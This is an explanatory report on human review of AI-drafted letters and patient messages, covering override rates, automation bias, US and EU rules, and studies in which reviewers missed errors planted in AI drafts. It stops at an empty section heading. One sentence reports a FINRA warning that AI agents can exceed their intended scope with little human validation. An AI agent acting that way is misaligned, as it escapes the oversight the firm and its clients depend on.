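# Human review of AI-drafted client communications: override rates, automation bias and whether review catches errors

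## What is human review of AI-drafted client communications, and who requires it?

In human review of AI-drafted client communications, an AI system drafts a message to a client, patient or customer, and a person, the reviewer, decides whether to send, change or discard it. Brokerages, clinics, law offices and consulting firms use this process for emails, letters and reports. The aim is to save typing while leaving the judgement to a person. Researchers can test whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers remove.

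The practice is growing along with business use of generative AI. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reported that a quarter of US brokerage firms have told their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. That figure covers all uses of generative AI. FINRA (2025), in its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, listed drafting among the common uses but found that firms mostly use the tools to summarise documents and extract information from them.

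### One letter, from question to reply

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 58-year-old woman has an annuity, a contract with an insurer that will pay her an income later. She writes to her adviser at a US brokerage to ask what it would cost her to withdraw $40,000 this spring to help her daughter buy a flat.

The firm's AI system takes the contract's value ($200,000), the insurer's schedule of surrender charges (fees for taking money out early), her date of birth and notes of past meetings from her file, and drafts a four-paragraph reply for the adviser within seconds. According to the draft, she can withdraw 10% of the contract, or $20,000, free of charge each year, and will pay a 5% charge, or $1,000, on the other $20,000. The tone is warm and the multiplication is right, but the 5% rate doesn't apply until after the contract's anniversary in June. Until then the charge is 6%, so a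 spring withdrawal costs $1,200.

The adviser can send the draft as it stands, edit it, or reject it and write his own reply. Edits range from a friendlier greeting to a corrected charge. An override occurs when a reviewer rejects a machine's output or changes its substance. If the adviser opens the schedule, sees the 6%, and fixes the figure before sending the letter, he has overridden the draft. Changing only the greeting would not be an override under this definition, but researchers differ on whether small edits count, so a published override rate means little unless the reader knows which edits it includes.

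Now suppose he has forty replies waiting, reads the letter, finds it clear and sends it. The $1,000 is now an escaped error, meaning an error still in the message when it goes out. If he didn't check the schedule because the system is usually right about such things, he has shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that can result. Sending the wrong charge is an error of commission, because he acted on wrong machine advice. If the draft also lacked a tax warning and he didn't notice, that is an error of omission.

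Measuring review across a firm, rather than for a single letter, requires rates. Suppose the system writes 1,000 letters and 100 contain an error that matters. The draft error rate, q, is then 10%. Reviewers remove the error from 60 of those 100, so the detection rate, d, is 60%, and 40 errors remain. They also reject, or change in substance, 45 of the 900 letters that had nothing wrong with them, so the false override rate, f, is 5%. The override rate, O, is all overrides divided by all drafts reviewed. Here it is 105 in 1,000, or 10.5%, provided no reviewer reworked a flawed letter and left its error in place. A firm can read O almost directly from its logs, but to calculate the other three rates, somebody has to know which drafts were flawed.

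### What it takes to notice an error

The wrong surrender charge is among the easiest errors to catch. The correct figure is in the file, the figure on the screen is an obvious thing to check, and checking it takes a minute.

A missing warning is harder to catch. The client is 58, and US tax law usually adds a 10% tax to the taxable part of an annuity withdrawal before the age of 59½. If the draft omits this, every sentence in it may still be true. To notice the gap, the adviser has to know what a complete letter would contain and compare the draft with it. Regulators treat such gaps as errors. In its published answers on Rule 2210, which governs brokers' communications with the public, FINRA explains that a firm may not leave out a material fact if the omission would make a message misleading. Linking to the full terms does not correct a message that is misleading on its face.

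A draft may also cite an invented source. Suppose it says that clause 7.3 of the client's contract waives the charge for a family home purchase, but the contract has no such clause. This is usually called a hallucination, which FINRA defines as inaccurate or misleading information that a model generates and presents as fact. A precise citation makes the claim look as if someone has already checked it. The adviser has to check the contract to find the error, because reading the letter more slowly won't reveal it.

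The last kind is advice that is sound in general but wrong for this client. Suppose the draft ends by suggesting that she avoid the charge next time by moving the whole contract into a newer annuity with easier withdrawals. That is reasonable for some people, but a switch may start a new period of surrender charges, and this client told the adviser in January that her husband is ill and they will need the income early. She said so by phone, and nobody put the call in the file. Human brokers already make this sort of mistake. FINRA keeps finding switches recommended without regard to surrender charges and lost benefits, and recommendations with no reasonable basis for thinking they suit the particular customer. One of its warning signs is a broker who records the same rationale for quite different customers, a pattern that a drafting system could also produce if it falls back on stock reasoning.

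A single detection rate can hide these differences, because a reviewer could catch nearly every wrong figure and almost no ill-fitting advice. The differences also affect which checks need a human reviewer. A second program could probably compare the charge with the schedule more reliably than a tired adviser, but it could not take account of a phone call that nobody wrote down.

### Three reasons to have a reviewer

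A client would say that the adviser reads an AI-drafted letter to catch mistakes. The firm's lawyer might say that a named person has to answer for what the firm sends. For the compliance officer, it may be enough that the firm's procedures require a sign-off and the system has recorded one.

These are different purposes, and a review can serve one while failing another. An adviser who approves a letter without reading it puts a name on it and completes the compliance record, but catches no errors. The review may even leave the adviser worse off, since he now takes the blame for an error he had little chance of finding. The scholar Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because he absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the driver.

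Her phrase appears in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The supervisor counts oversight as meaningful only if a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and as effective only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. In the example of 1,000 letters, the reviewers meet this standard if the benefit of removing 60 errors outweighs any harm they did by changing 45 sound letters. A record that somebody approved all 1,000 letters would not show whether the reviewers met it.

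### Who requires it

US securities rules clearly make the firm responsible for the annuity letter, but they are less strict about whether a person must read it. FINRA has stated since May 2024 that firms are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI system generates them. The ordinary standards apply, so a message must be fair and balanced, with no false, misleading, promissory or exaggerated claims. If the firm uses AI to make a recommendation to a retail customer, it must also follow Regulation Best Interest, the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule that brokers may not put their own interests ahead of the customer's.

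Whether anyone must approve a message before it goes out depends largely on how many people will get it. Material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a registered principal, meaning a licensed supervisor, generally has to approve it first, with exceptions such as general market commentary that promotes nothing. A reply to one client is "correspondence". For correspondence, a firm needs written review procedures, staff training, and surveillance and follow-up to ensure compliance, but FINRA notes that the procedures need not require review of every item before first use. So under these rules, the adviser's check of the annuity letter is mostly the firm's own choice. But if a drafting system produces nearly the same letter for thirty clients in a month, the letter could count as a retail communication even if the firm didn't intend it to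 be one.

Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA's 2026 oversight report is much more specific about monitoring than the previous one. FINRA lists practices that firms using generative AI "may want to consider", including human review of model outputs with regular checks for errors or bias, logs of prompts and outputs, and a record of which model version the firm used when. FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements, and the generative-AI section gives no figure for how often reviewers should change a draft. FINRA does criticize some firms for reviewing electronic messages without taking adequate samples or searching for targeted keywords, but this kind of review monitors the overall flow of messages, and a firm could do it well while its advisers approved drafts without reading them.

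A newer worry is that AI will act without human review. FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora, it warns that AI agents, software that carries out tasks of one or several steps with minimal or no human validation, can go beyond their intended scope and compound hallucinated errors. The report suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

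European law addresses automation bias more explicitly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and to disregard or override its output. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed it. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by White & Case, reports that this regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation.

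Even then, most client letters will fall outside Article 14. The stand-alone high-risk category consists of listed uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Answering a question about an annuity withdrawal is not one of them. A letter refusing someone a loan comes closer because the credit assessment behind it may well be high-risk, but that classification would come from the assessment rather than the drafting of the letter.

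For lawyers and clinicians, the obligation is personal and much older. The American Bar Association's model rules, on which most US states base their own, require lawyers to represent clients competently and to supervise non-lawyers who help with the work. Doctors and nurses owe patients a duty of care whether a person or software drafted the message. These duties apply fully even to a message sent to one person, where FINRA's rules on prior approval are loosest.

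### Twelve mistaken assumptions

All these arrangements depend on the human reviewer making a difference. The European Union paper lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that the supervisor considers mistaken, most of them illustrated with a real case. The cases come from automated decisions in policing, medicine, welfare and transport, and none involves a client letter.

1. The system will meet only the conditions its designers had in mind. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.
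2. It will hand unusual cases to a person. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a British NHS service used, failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.
3. Automation leaves human judgement alone. When 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, their accuracy fell significantly in the cases where the suggestion was wrong.
4. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Police in Durham, England, had the final say on custody but frequently followed a risk score.
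5. The overseer has the authority to decide. When England's exam regulator standardised grades by algorithm in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how it used the algorithm.
6. People and machines work better together. Boeing expected its automatic stabiliser system and its pilots to complement each other on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed.
7. The overseer has a workable way to override. Advisers in Polish job centres could formally change an algorithm's classification of a job seeker, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade it.
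8. Explanations improve oversight. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong antidepressant recommendations did damage when they came with simple, easily grasped explanations.
9. Oversight can make up for a weak system. The suppliers of IBM's Watson for Oncology counted on doctors to catch its unsuitable recommendations, and many doctors lacked the time or the understanding to do so.
10. Overseers know what to do. Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of partner violence.
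11. Overseers are able to do it. The safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was watching a television show on her phone.
12. Overseers have the right intentions. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, many welfare staff processed automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that favoured volume over accuracy.

The list is uneven as evidence. The radiology and antidepressant items are experiments. Most of the others are failures picked to illustrate a point, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often, and the Watson account rests on a Medium blog post. Some items also apply poorly to client letters. A driver has seconds to take over from a car, while an adviser can finish checking a letter before it goes out, if the firm allows the time.

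Other assumptions on the list apply almost unchanged. The drafting system in the annuity case could not have known about the husband's illness, so it could not have flagged the case as unusual and passed it to a person. An adviser with forty replies in the queue and a target for clearing them is in much the same position as the Robodebt staff. A firm that knows its drafts contain errors, and sends them to reviewers instead of fixing the system, is making the ninth assumption. The supervisor goes furthest on the fourth, saying that a process is in effect automated where a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. On that view, the adviser who clicked send without opening the schedule did not review the letter.

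## How often do reviewers catch errors planted in machine-written work?

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch errors is to give them drafts that contain known mistakes, called seeded errors. The published experiment closest to the annuity letter comes from medicine, where reviewers missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. On other tasks, people have answered correctly in about a fifth to about four fifths of the cases where the machine was wrong.

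### Twenty physicians and eighteen patient messages

Biro and colleagues published the medical experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it. The researchers recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician read 18 messages that patients might send through a clinic's website, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the 18 drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, though no replies went to real patients, and the researchers checked whether the edits had removed the errors.

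The average physician missed 66.6% of the four flawed drafts, a detection rate of about a third. Only one physician fixed all four. Each flawed draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. The average was just over 13, so the four drafts must have been about equally hard, and no single draft explains the low detection rate.

In a survey, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate. Of the 20 physicians, 18 called the drafts trustworthy and 19 let at least one flawed reply through, so at least 17 did both. Their trust is understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. But the overlap means that a firm can't learn much about its detection rate by asking reviewers whether they trust the tool.

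Omissions apparently didn't account for most of the misses. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, note that Biro's physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. The language models that Fox and colleagues tested as checkers of clinical notes were much worse at catching omissions. Given a flawed note and its correct version, they scored the flawed one lower 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% of the time when something was missing, where chance would give 50%. Physicians may catch omissions because they compare a reply with what they would have written themselves, but four drafts are too few to settle that.

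Twenty physicians reviewing four drafts each made 80 decisions, which is also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Even if all 80 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 44%, and the true uncertainty is wider because the same physicians and drafts recur throughout.

A bigger gap is that the summary mentions no physicians who answered the same messages without drafts, so the experiment can't show that the drafts caused the misses. Suppose one flawed draft failed to tell a patient with chest pain to go to an emergency department. The draft did harm if nearly every physician writing from scratch would have included that advice, but not if two thirds of them would have left it out anyway.

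The same gap makes it impossible to say whether reviewed AI drafts are safer than replies physicians write themselves. Physicians sent about 15% of the replies with a planted error still in them, because four of every 18 drafts were flawed and two thirds of those got through. That share depends on how many flawed drafts the researchers chose to include. At a clinic where 3% of drafts are flawed, the same detection rate would leave errors in 2% of messages. Whether 2% is good depends on how often physicians make comparable mistakes in their own replies and how often they spoil sound drafts by editing them, and the summary gives neither figure.

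Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, compared AI drafts with unaided writing but planted no errors. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways, by writing from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and by telling the model how to change its draft. Other surgeons from the group rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them. Harmful ratings were rare, with 14 for answers written from scratch, 7 for edited drafts and 5 for drafts revised by instruction. The drafts helped on average, but the comparison somewhat overstates their benefit. Surgeons writing from scratch averaged only 90 characters an answer, against 335 for edited drafts, and some of the short answers may have scored badly for what they left out.

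When editing directly, the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. One surgeon left in advice to wait a week before washing the hair because it was "not completely wrong", although he tells his own patients to wait two. Average results can still be good with such light review as long as the drafts are usually right. Planting errors tests what happens when a draft is wrong.

### The same people, easy errors and hard ones

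How often reviewers catch an error also depends on the kind of error. The best evidence comes from a different task, checking figures supposedly extracted by an AI from company reports. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a crowdworking site. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Scopes 1, 2 and 3 are a company's own emissions, those from the electricity it buys, and those elsewhere in its supply chain. The researchers had in fact written the AI's suggestions by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables. They scored only the last seven tables, for which four of the suggested figures were wrong and three were right.

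Participants caught 82% of the garbled numbers, such as those with two digits confused. They caught about 77% of the figures that appeared in the table but belonged to another year or scope. They caught 31% of the figures that broke a rule about valid values, although the rules were shown at the bottom of every screen.

Because the question had only two answers, random guessing would have caught about half of the errors. The 31% is therefore worse than chance, as people mostly judged the incorrect figures to be right. The 82% is also somewhat less impressive than it looks, because some of those correct answers could have been guesses. Biro's physicians were unlikely to succeed by guessing, because they had to find the error in a paragraph and rewrite it.

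The figure suggested for one table was correct, but people could only recognize this if they knew the difference between two methods of counting emissions from bought electricity. Only 21% accepted the figure and 79% overrode it, so a lack of knowledge led people to reject good output as well as accept bad output.

Beck and colleagues also varied the conditions of the work, with modest results:

- Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure wrong. They marked fewer figures wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy came out slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, and even that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took.
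- Half saw three correct suggestions at the start and half saw three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the rest.
- Half could win a bonus of 75 pence, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. This didn't help either, though a small prize that nine people in ten will not win is a weak test of incentives.

The extra typing matters most for client letters, where changing the substance of a draft nearly always takes more work than approving it. It lowered both the detection rate and the false override rate. Because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, the two effects roughly cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel in the same way at a firm where one draft in fifty is flawed.

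Participants' prior attitudes to AI were a stronger predictor. About 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but caught more errors, and were more accurate overall. The study did not randomly assign these attitudes, so the result doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would make them more accurate.

The finding about early errors is surprising because people seem to learn from watching an AI fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five mistakes. They then asked how much each person would pay to use the tool on a task worth 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. But these participants were shown which diagrams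 had failed and a summary of the error rate, while Beck's participants had to spot the early mistakes themselves. The two experiments also measure different things, since someone can think less of a tool without checking its next answer more carefully.

### The same wrong mark from a machine and a colleague

Beck's participants all believed they were checking an AI, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been tougher on a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with school marking in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece each received a piece of student work in their own field, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a proposed mark of five out of ten, labelled as coming from either an AI system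 or a human colleague. The mark was always wrong, either too harsh (the work deserved an eight) or too lenient (it deserved a two). Each teacher then gave a final mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI gave final marks that were 22% further from the correct mark than those given by teachers who thought it came from a colleague. Whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague made no detectable difference when the proposed mark was too lenient.

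The 22% is relative, so if teachers correcting a colleague's mark ended up one mark off on average, those correcting the AI's ended up 1.22 marks off. It can't be converted into a detection rate, because the same average could come from a few more teachers leaving the five unchanged or from most teachers moving it slightly less. Neither account mentions teachers who marked the work without seeing a proposed mark, a comparison that would show how far any suggestion, human or machine, shifts teachers' marks towards it.

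Unlike the others, this experiment isolates the effect of the AI label. It suggests that part of what looks like automation bias is deference to any answer already on the page, with additional deference to machines in some cases. A law firm worried that partners approve AI drafts too readily should probably ask how carefully they read junior colleagues' drafts.

The experiment with teachers roughly agrees with Beck's result. Beck and colleagues compared more and less sceptical people with each other, and among the teachers, the extra deference to the AI was strongest in those most confident with technology. As a group, the teachers deferred more to harsh marks from the AI than to harsh marks from a colleague, even though on average they rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable, and most said they didn't want to use it. Megalokonomou was describing this group pattern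 when she told Dolan that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant".

### Consultants on a problem the AI got wrong

These experiments don't show how well people would have done without machine output. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) included a group that worked without it. The study, run with the Boston Consulting Group, gave 373 of the firm's consultants a business case in which they had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet in the case looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers chose the case because the April 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the wrong recommendation even when given both the spreadsheet and the interviews.

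Consultants without AI recommended the right brand 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those using GPT-4 and 60% for those who also took a short course on how to prompt it. The difference between the two AI groups is less certain than the difference between either of them and the unaided group, but the course didn't prevent the drop in accuracy.

The AI also made the recommendations more persuasive. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored them for clarity and coherence on a ten-point scale, giving averages of 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with AI, and 7.3 with AI and the course. Even wrong recommendations scored higher when consultants had used AI. A partner looking for weak reasoning would therefore have seen fewer signs of the mistake than if the consultant had made it without AI.

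These percentages aren't detection rates, because the consultants worked with the model in a chat window and wrote their own recommendations instead of reviewing a finished draft. They may also have received different answers from the model. It is very old by now, and current models get far more such problems right. Even in 2023, the consultants using AI did much better than their colleagues without it on a separate set of 18 tasks that suited it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often an AI will be wrong today. It does show that skilled people working in their own field, with a stake in the result, did worse with an AI that was wrong than with no AI. The company rewarded honest effort with recognition that counted towards annual bonuses, and the bottom 5% of performers lost that recognition.

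### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Similar losses appear when doctors get bad diagnostic advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the doctors and put deliberate errors into those for three of the six cases for the other half.

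The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when all the advice was sound and 76.1% when some of it was flawed. A broader score for the quality of their reasoning fell from 84.9% to 73.3%. These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole difference comes from the other three, where the top diagnosis of the group with flawed advice would have been right only about 62% of the time.

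The comparison group here received good AI advice rather than none, so part of the gap may come from bad advice misleading doctors and part from the lack of good advice that would have helped them. Doctors with no chatbot might have scored anywhere between the two groups, or below both. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below baseline and correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely.

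Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used much the same design with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups got wrong advice in three of six cases, and one group also got a warning cue, which raised scores. Because both groups got the wrong advice, the trial measures the effect of the cue but not the effect of the advice.

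The steepest fall in accuracy comes from the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the European supervisor cites. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. Very experienced readers were therefore more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to be right when the suggestion was wrong, but they still misrated more than half of those mammograms.

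### Errors that nobody planted

Some studies of doctors reviewing real AI output report much better results. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model from Google. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The cardiologists spotted most of the hallucinations, and together with the model they made fewer errors overall. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition.

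These results count against the most pessimistic reading of Biro's experiment, but each has a limitation. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucination that fooled them. Researchers who plant errors avoid this problem because they know which ones everybody missed. A doctor correcting notes she dictated knows what she said, and she has good reason to look for serious errors when most notes contain one. An adviser approving a letter has no such memory to check it against, and less reason to look for errors because the letter is probably fine.

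*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a less encouraging result. When the model's answer was biased, physicians who saw it often left their own diagnosis unchanged or made it worse. They also tended to rate those answers poorly, so they may have sensed a problem without being able to correct it. The estimates are so imprecise that only their direction means much.

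No published trial appears to have given practising lawyers AI drafts with planted errors and measured how many they caught, even though *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when to rely on legal AI, treats the share of incorrect output that people catch as the most critical rate. The paper argues that lawyers can find a controlling case missing from a draft only by redoing the research, so reviewing the output can't discharge their duty "even in principle".

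That seems too strong. Biro's physicians found some omissions, presumably because they knew what a good reply would contain, and a specialist lawyer may well notice that the leading case is missing. The argument is more convincing when a lawyer is working outside her usual field, or when the missing authority dates from last month and she hasn't heard of it.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India on how much they verify AI output. Those who had met fabricated citations several times rated themselves 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for those who never had. Being caught out may teach students to check, or students who check may find more fabrications; the survey doesn't show which. The ratings are also self-reported, and the Greek teachers are a reason to doubt that students check as much as they say.

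### The rates side by side

The table gives the main results for people who saw wrong machine output. Only the first two rows contain strict detection rates. In the other rows, people had to reach their own answer.

| Study | People and task | Items with wrong AI output | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, from PcMED Project | 20 physicians approving replies to patients | 4 of 18 | About 33% of flawed drafts fixed | None mentioned |
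| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers checking figures | 4 of 7 scored | 82%, about 77% or 31% of errors caught, by type | None without AI suggestions |
| Dratsch and colleagues, from *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists rating mammograms | 12 of 40 | 19.8% to 45.5% rated correctly, by experience | 79.7% to 82.3% when the suggestion was right |
| Trial of AI-trained physicians | 44 doctors diagnosing written cases | 3 of 6 | 76.1% of top diagnoses correct, apparently over all six cases | 90.5% with sound AI advice |
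| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 373 consultants on one business case | 1 of 1 | 60% or 70.6% correct | 84.5% without AI |
| Goulas and colleagues | Over 1,300 teachers revising a mark | 1 of 1 | No share caught; harsh AI marks left a 22% larger gap | The same mark with a colleague's label |

An average of these results, at about half of errors caught, would not describe any actual group of reviewers. If each participant counted equally, it would mostly reflect Beck's online workers, and if each study counted equally, it would depend on which studies happened to exist. It would also mix a yes-or-no judgement, where guessing catches half of the errors, with tasks where a guess would almost never produce the right correction.

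The difficulty of the planted errors alone can change the catch rate as much as any other factor in the table. In the same afternoon's work, Beck's participants caught 82% of the easier errors but only 31% of the harder ones. Reviewers will therefore seem more vigilant in a study that plants misspelled names than in one that plants subtle misreadings of a contract. Neither result is much use for judging an office's reviewers without knowing which errors its drafts contain.

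These experiments may well overstate how much an adviser would catch, because errors were so common in them. From about a fifth to all of the items were flawed, and a good drafting system should be wrong much less often. An adviser who has approved sixty sound letters in a row has less reason to keep looking than someone who meets an error on every second screen.

Expertise and higher stakes probably help some reviewers catch more errors. A crowdworker has no training in emissions accounting and loses nothing by missing a wrong figure, while an adviser knows annuities and may have to answer for the letter. But the radiologists and consultants were also experts, and Biro's physicians were doing a familiar job, though without real patients.

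Of the 100 flawed letters in the earlier example, 67 would reach clients at the physicians' rate, but only 18 at the rate for garbled numbers. For a firm with no measurements of its own, the physicians' rate is the better guess, because the physicians were professionals approving prose addressed to a particular person. However, that rate is based on four drafts in another profession.

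## What do workplace records show about drafts, edits and errors that got through?

Hospitals keep the best workplace records of AI drafting, because their patient-messaging software logs when a draft appears, whether anyone uses it and when a reply goes out. In most published pilots, staff used between an eighth and two fifths of the drafts offered. The logs don't show how many errors reached patients, and researchers have rarely rechecked approved messages to find out. Most public knowledge of errors that got past review comes from court decisions, surveys and a few embarrassing consulting reports.

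### How often staff use the drafts

In July and August 2023, Stanford's health system offered GPT-4 drafts to staff in primary care and in its digestive and liver clinics. Staff who opened a patient's message saw a draft reply and could start from it or from a blank page. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 clinicians for five weeks and found that, on average, they used 20% of the available drafts as the basis of a reply. Clicking "start with draft" counted as use, even if the clinician then deleted the whole draft.

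That 20% averages the clinicians' individual rates, so a clinician who answered three messages counts as much as one who answered three hundred. Staff started from the draft in about 14.5% of the 9,621 replies for which one was available. Draft use also varied widely by role. In primary care, pharmacists used 44% of their drafts, while physicians and advanced practitioners used 15%.

A New York health system had almost the same result over a longer period. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) covered 75 staff from October 2023 to August 2024 and found a utilisation rate of 19.4%. The rate rose from 12% to about 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model.

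*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several other pilots. In one, by English and colleagues, 119 staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In another, by Afshar and colleagues, 27 physicians used 17.5% of drafts. The rate at that site later reached 35.8%, but 17 nurses had joined by then, so the change in users may partly explain the rise. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports the highest rate among the American pilots, 38%, for 323 staff in 13 specialties.

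Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in Groningen. The clinicians started from the AI draft 58% of the time, but in more than half of those cases almost none of the draft survived, perhaps because some clinicians had clicked on it by accident. 227 replies, about 25% of the total, matched the draft by at least 10%, and this share is much closer to the American figures than the 58% is.

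| Pilot | Period | Staff | Drafts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, Stanford | July–August 2023 | 162 | 20% (average per clinician) |
| Mandal and colleagues, New York | October 2023–August 2024 | 75 | 19.4% |
| English and colleagues, from Hu and colleagues | Published 2024 | 119 | 12% |
| Afshar and colleagues, from Hu and colleagues | Published 2024 | 27, later 44 | 17.5%, later 35.8% |
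| *An AI-Powered Strategy* | August 2023–July 2024 | 323 | 38% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, Groningen | March–June 2024 | 100 | 58% started, about 25% kept in part |

All of these pilots used models that are now old. Staff may well accept more of what a current model writes, but the published research doesn't yet cover current models. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, covered studies up to September 2025 and still found that use was low in live pilots and that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them.

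### Skipping a bad draft and fixing one

Staff who use only 20% of drafts are, to some extent, throwing out the bad ones. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran an automated checker over 1,570 drafts written by Stanford's live system between October 2024 and January 2025. Staff had used 132 of them. The checker, a language model that could see how clinicians had answered similar messages, flagged 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per unused one. The used drafts were less likely to leave part of the patient's question unanswered, get the patient's name wrong or contain another patient's data.

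So staff probably pick the better drafts, although simple questions may both produce better drafts and make staff more willing to use them. The checker was also inaccurate. When a physician marked the errors in 100 of the drafts, only 44% of the specific errors the checker had flagged matched the physician's, and it missed 42% of the errors the physician found.

A few kinds of error were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failing to send a patient for more urgent care and leaving out what to do if symptoms got worse. Chen and colleagues had expected this because they thought people would tend not to use drafts with obvious flaws but would miss subtle clinical errors. That theory is plausible, but these data barely support it. The largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132.

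The bigger problem is that staff choose which drafts to use before they check them for errors. Suppose they use 200 of 1,000 drafts and choose so well that only 12 of the 200 contain an error that matters. If they then fix a third of those, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, eight flawed replies go out, regardless of how good or bad the 800 unused drafts were. Chen and colleagues compared used drafts with unused ones, but their dataset also included the final replies, so it should be possible to run a similar checker on what patients received.

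### Why an edit may not be a correction

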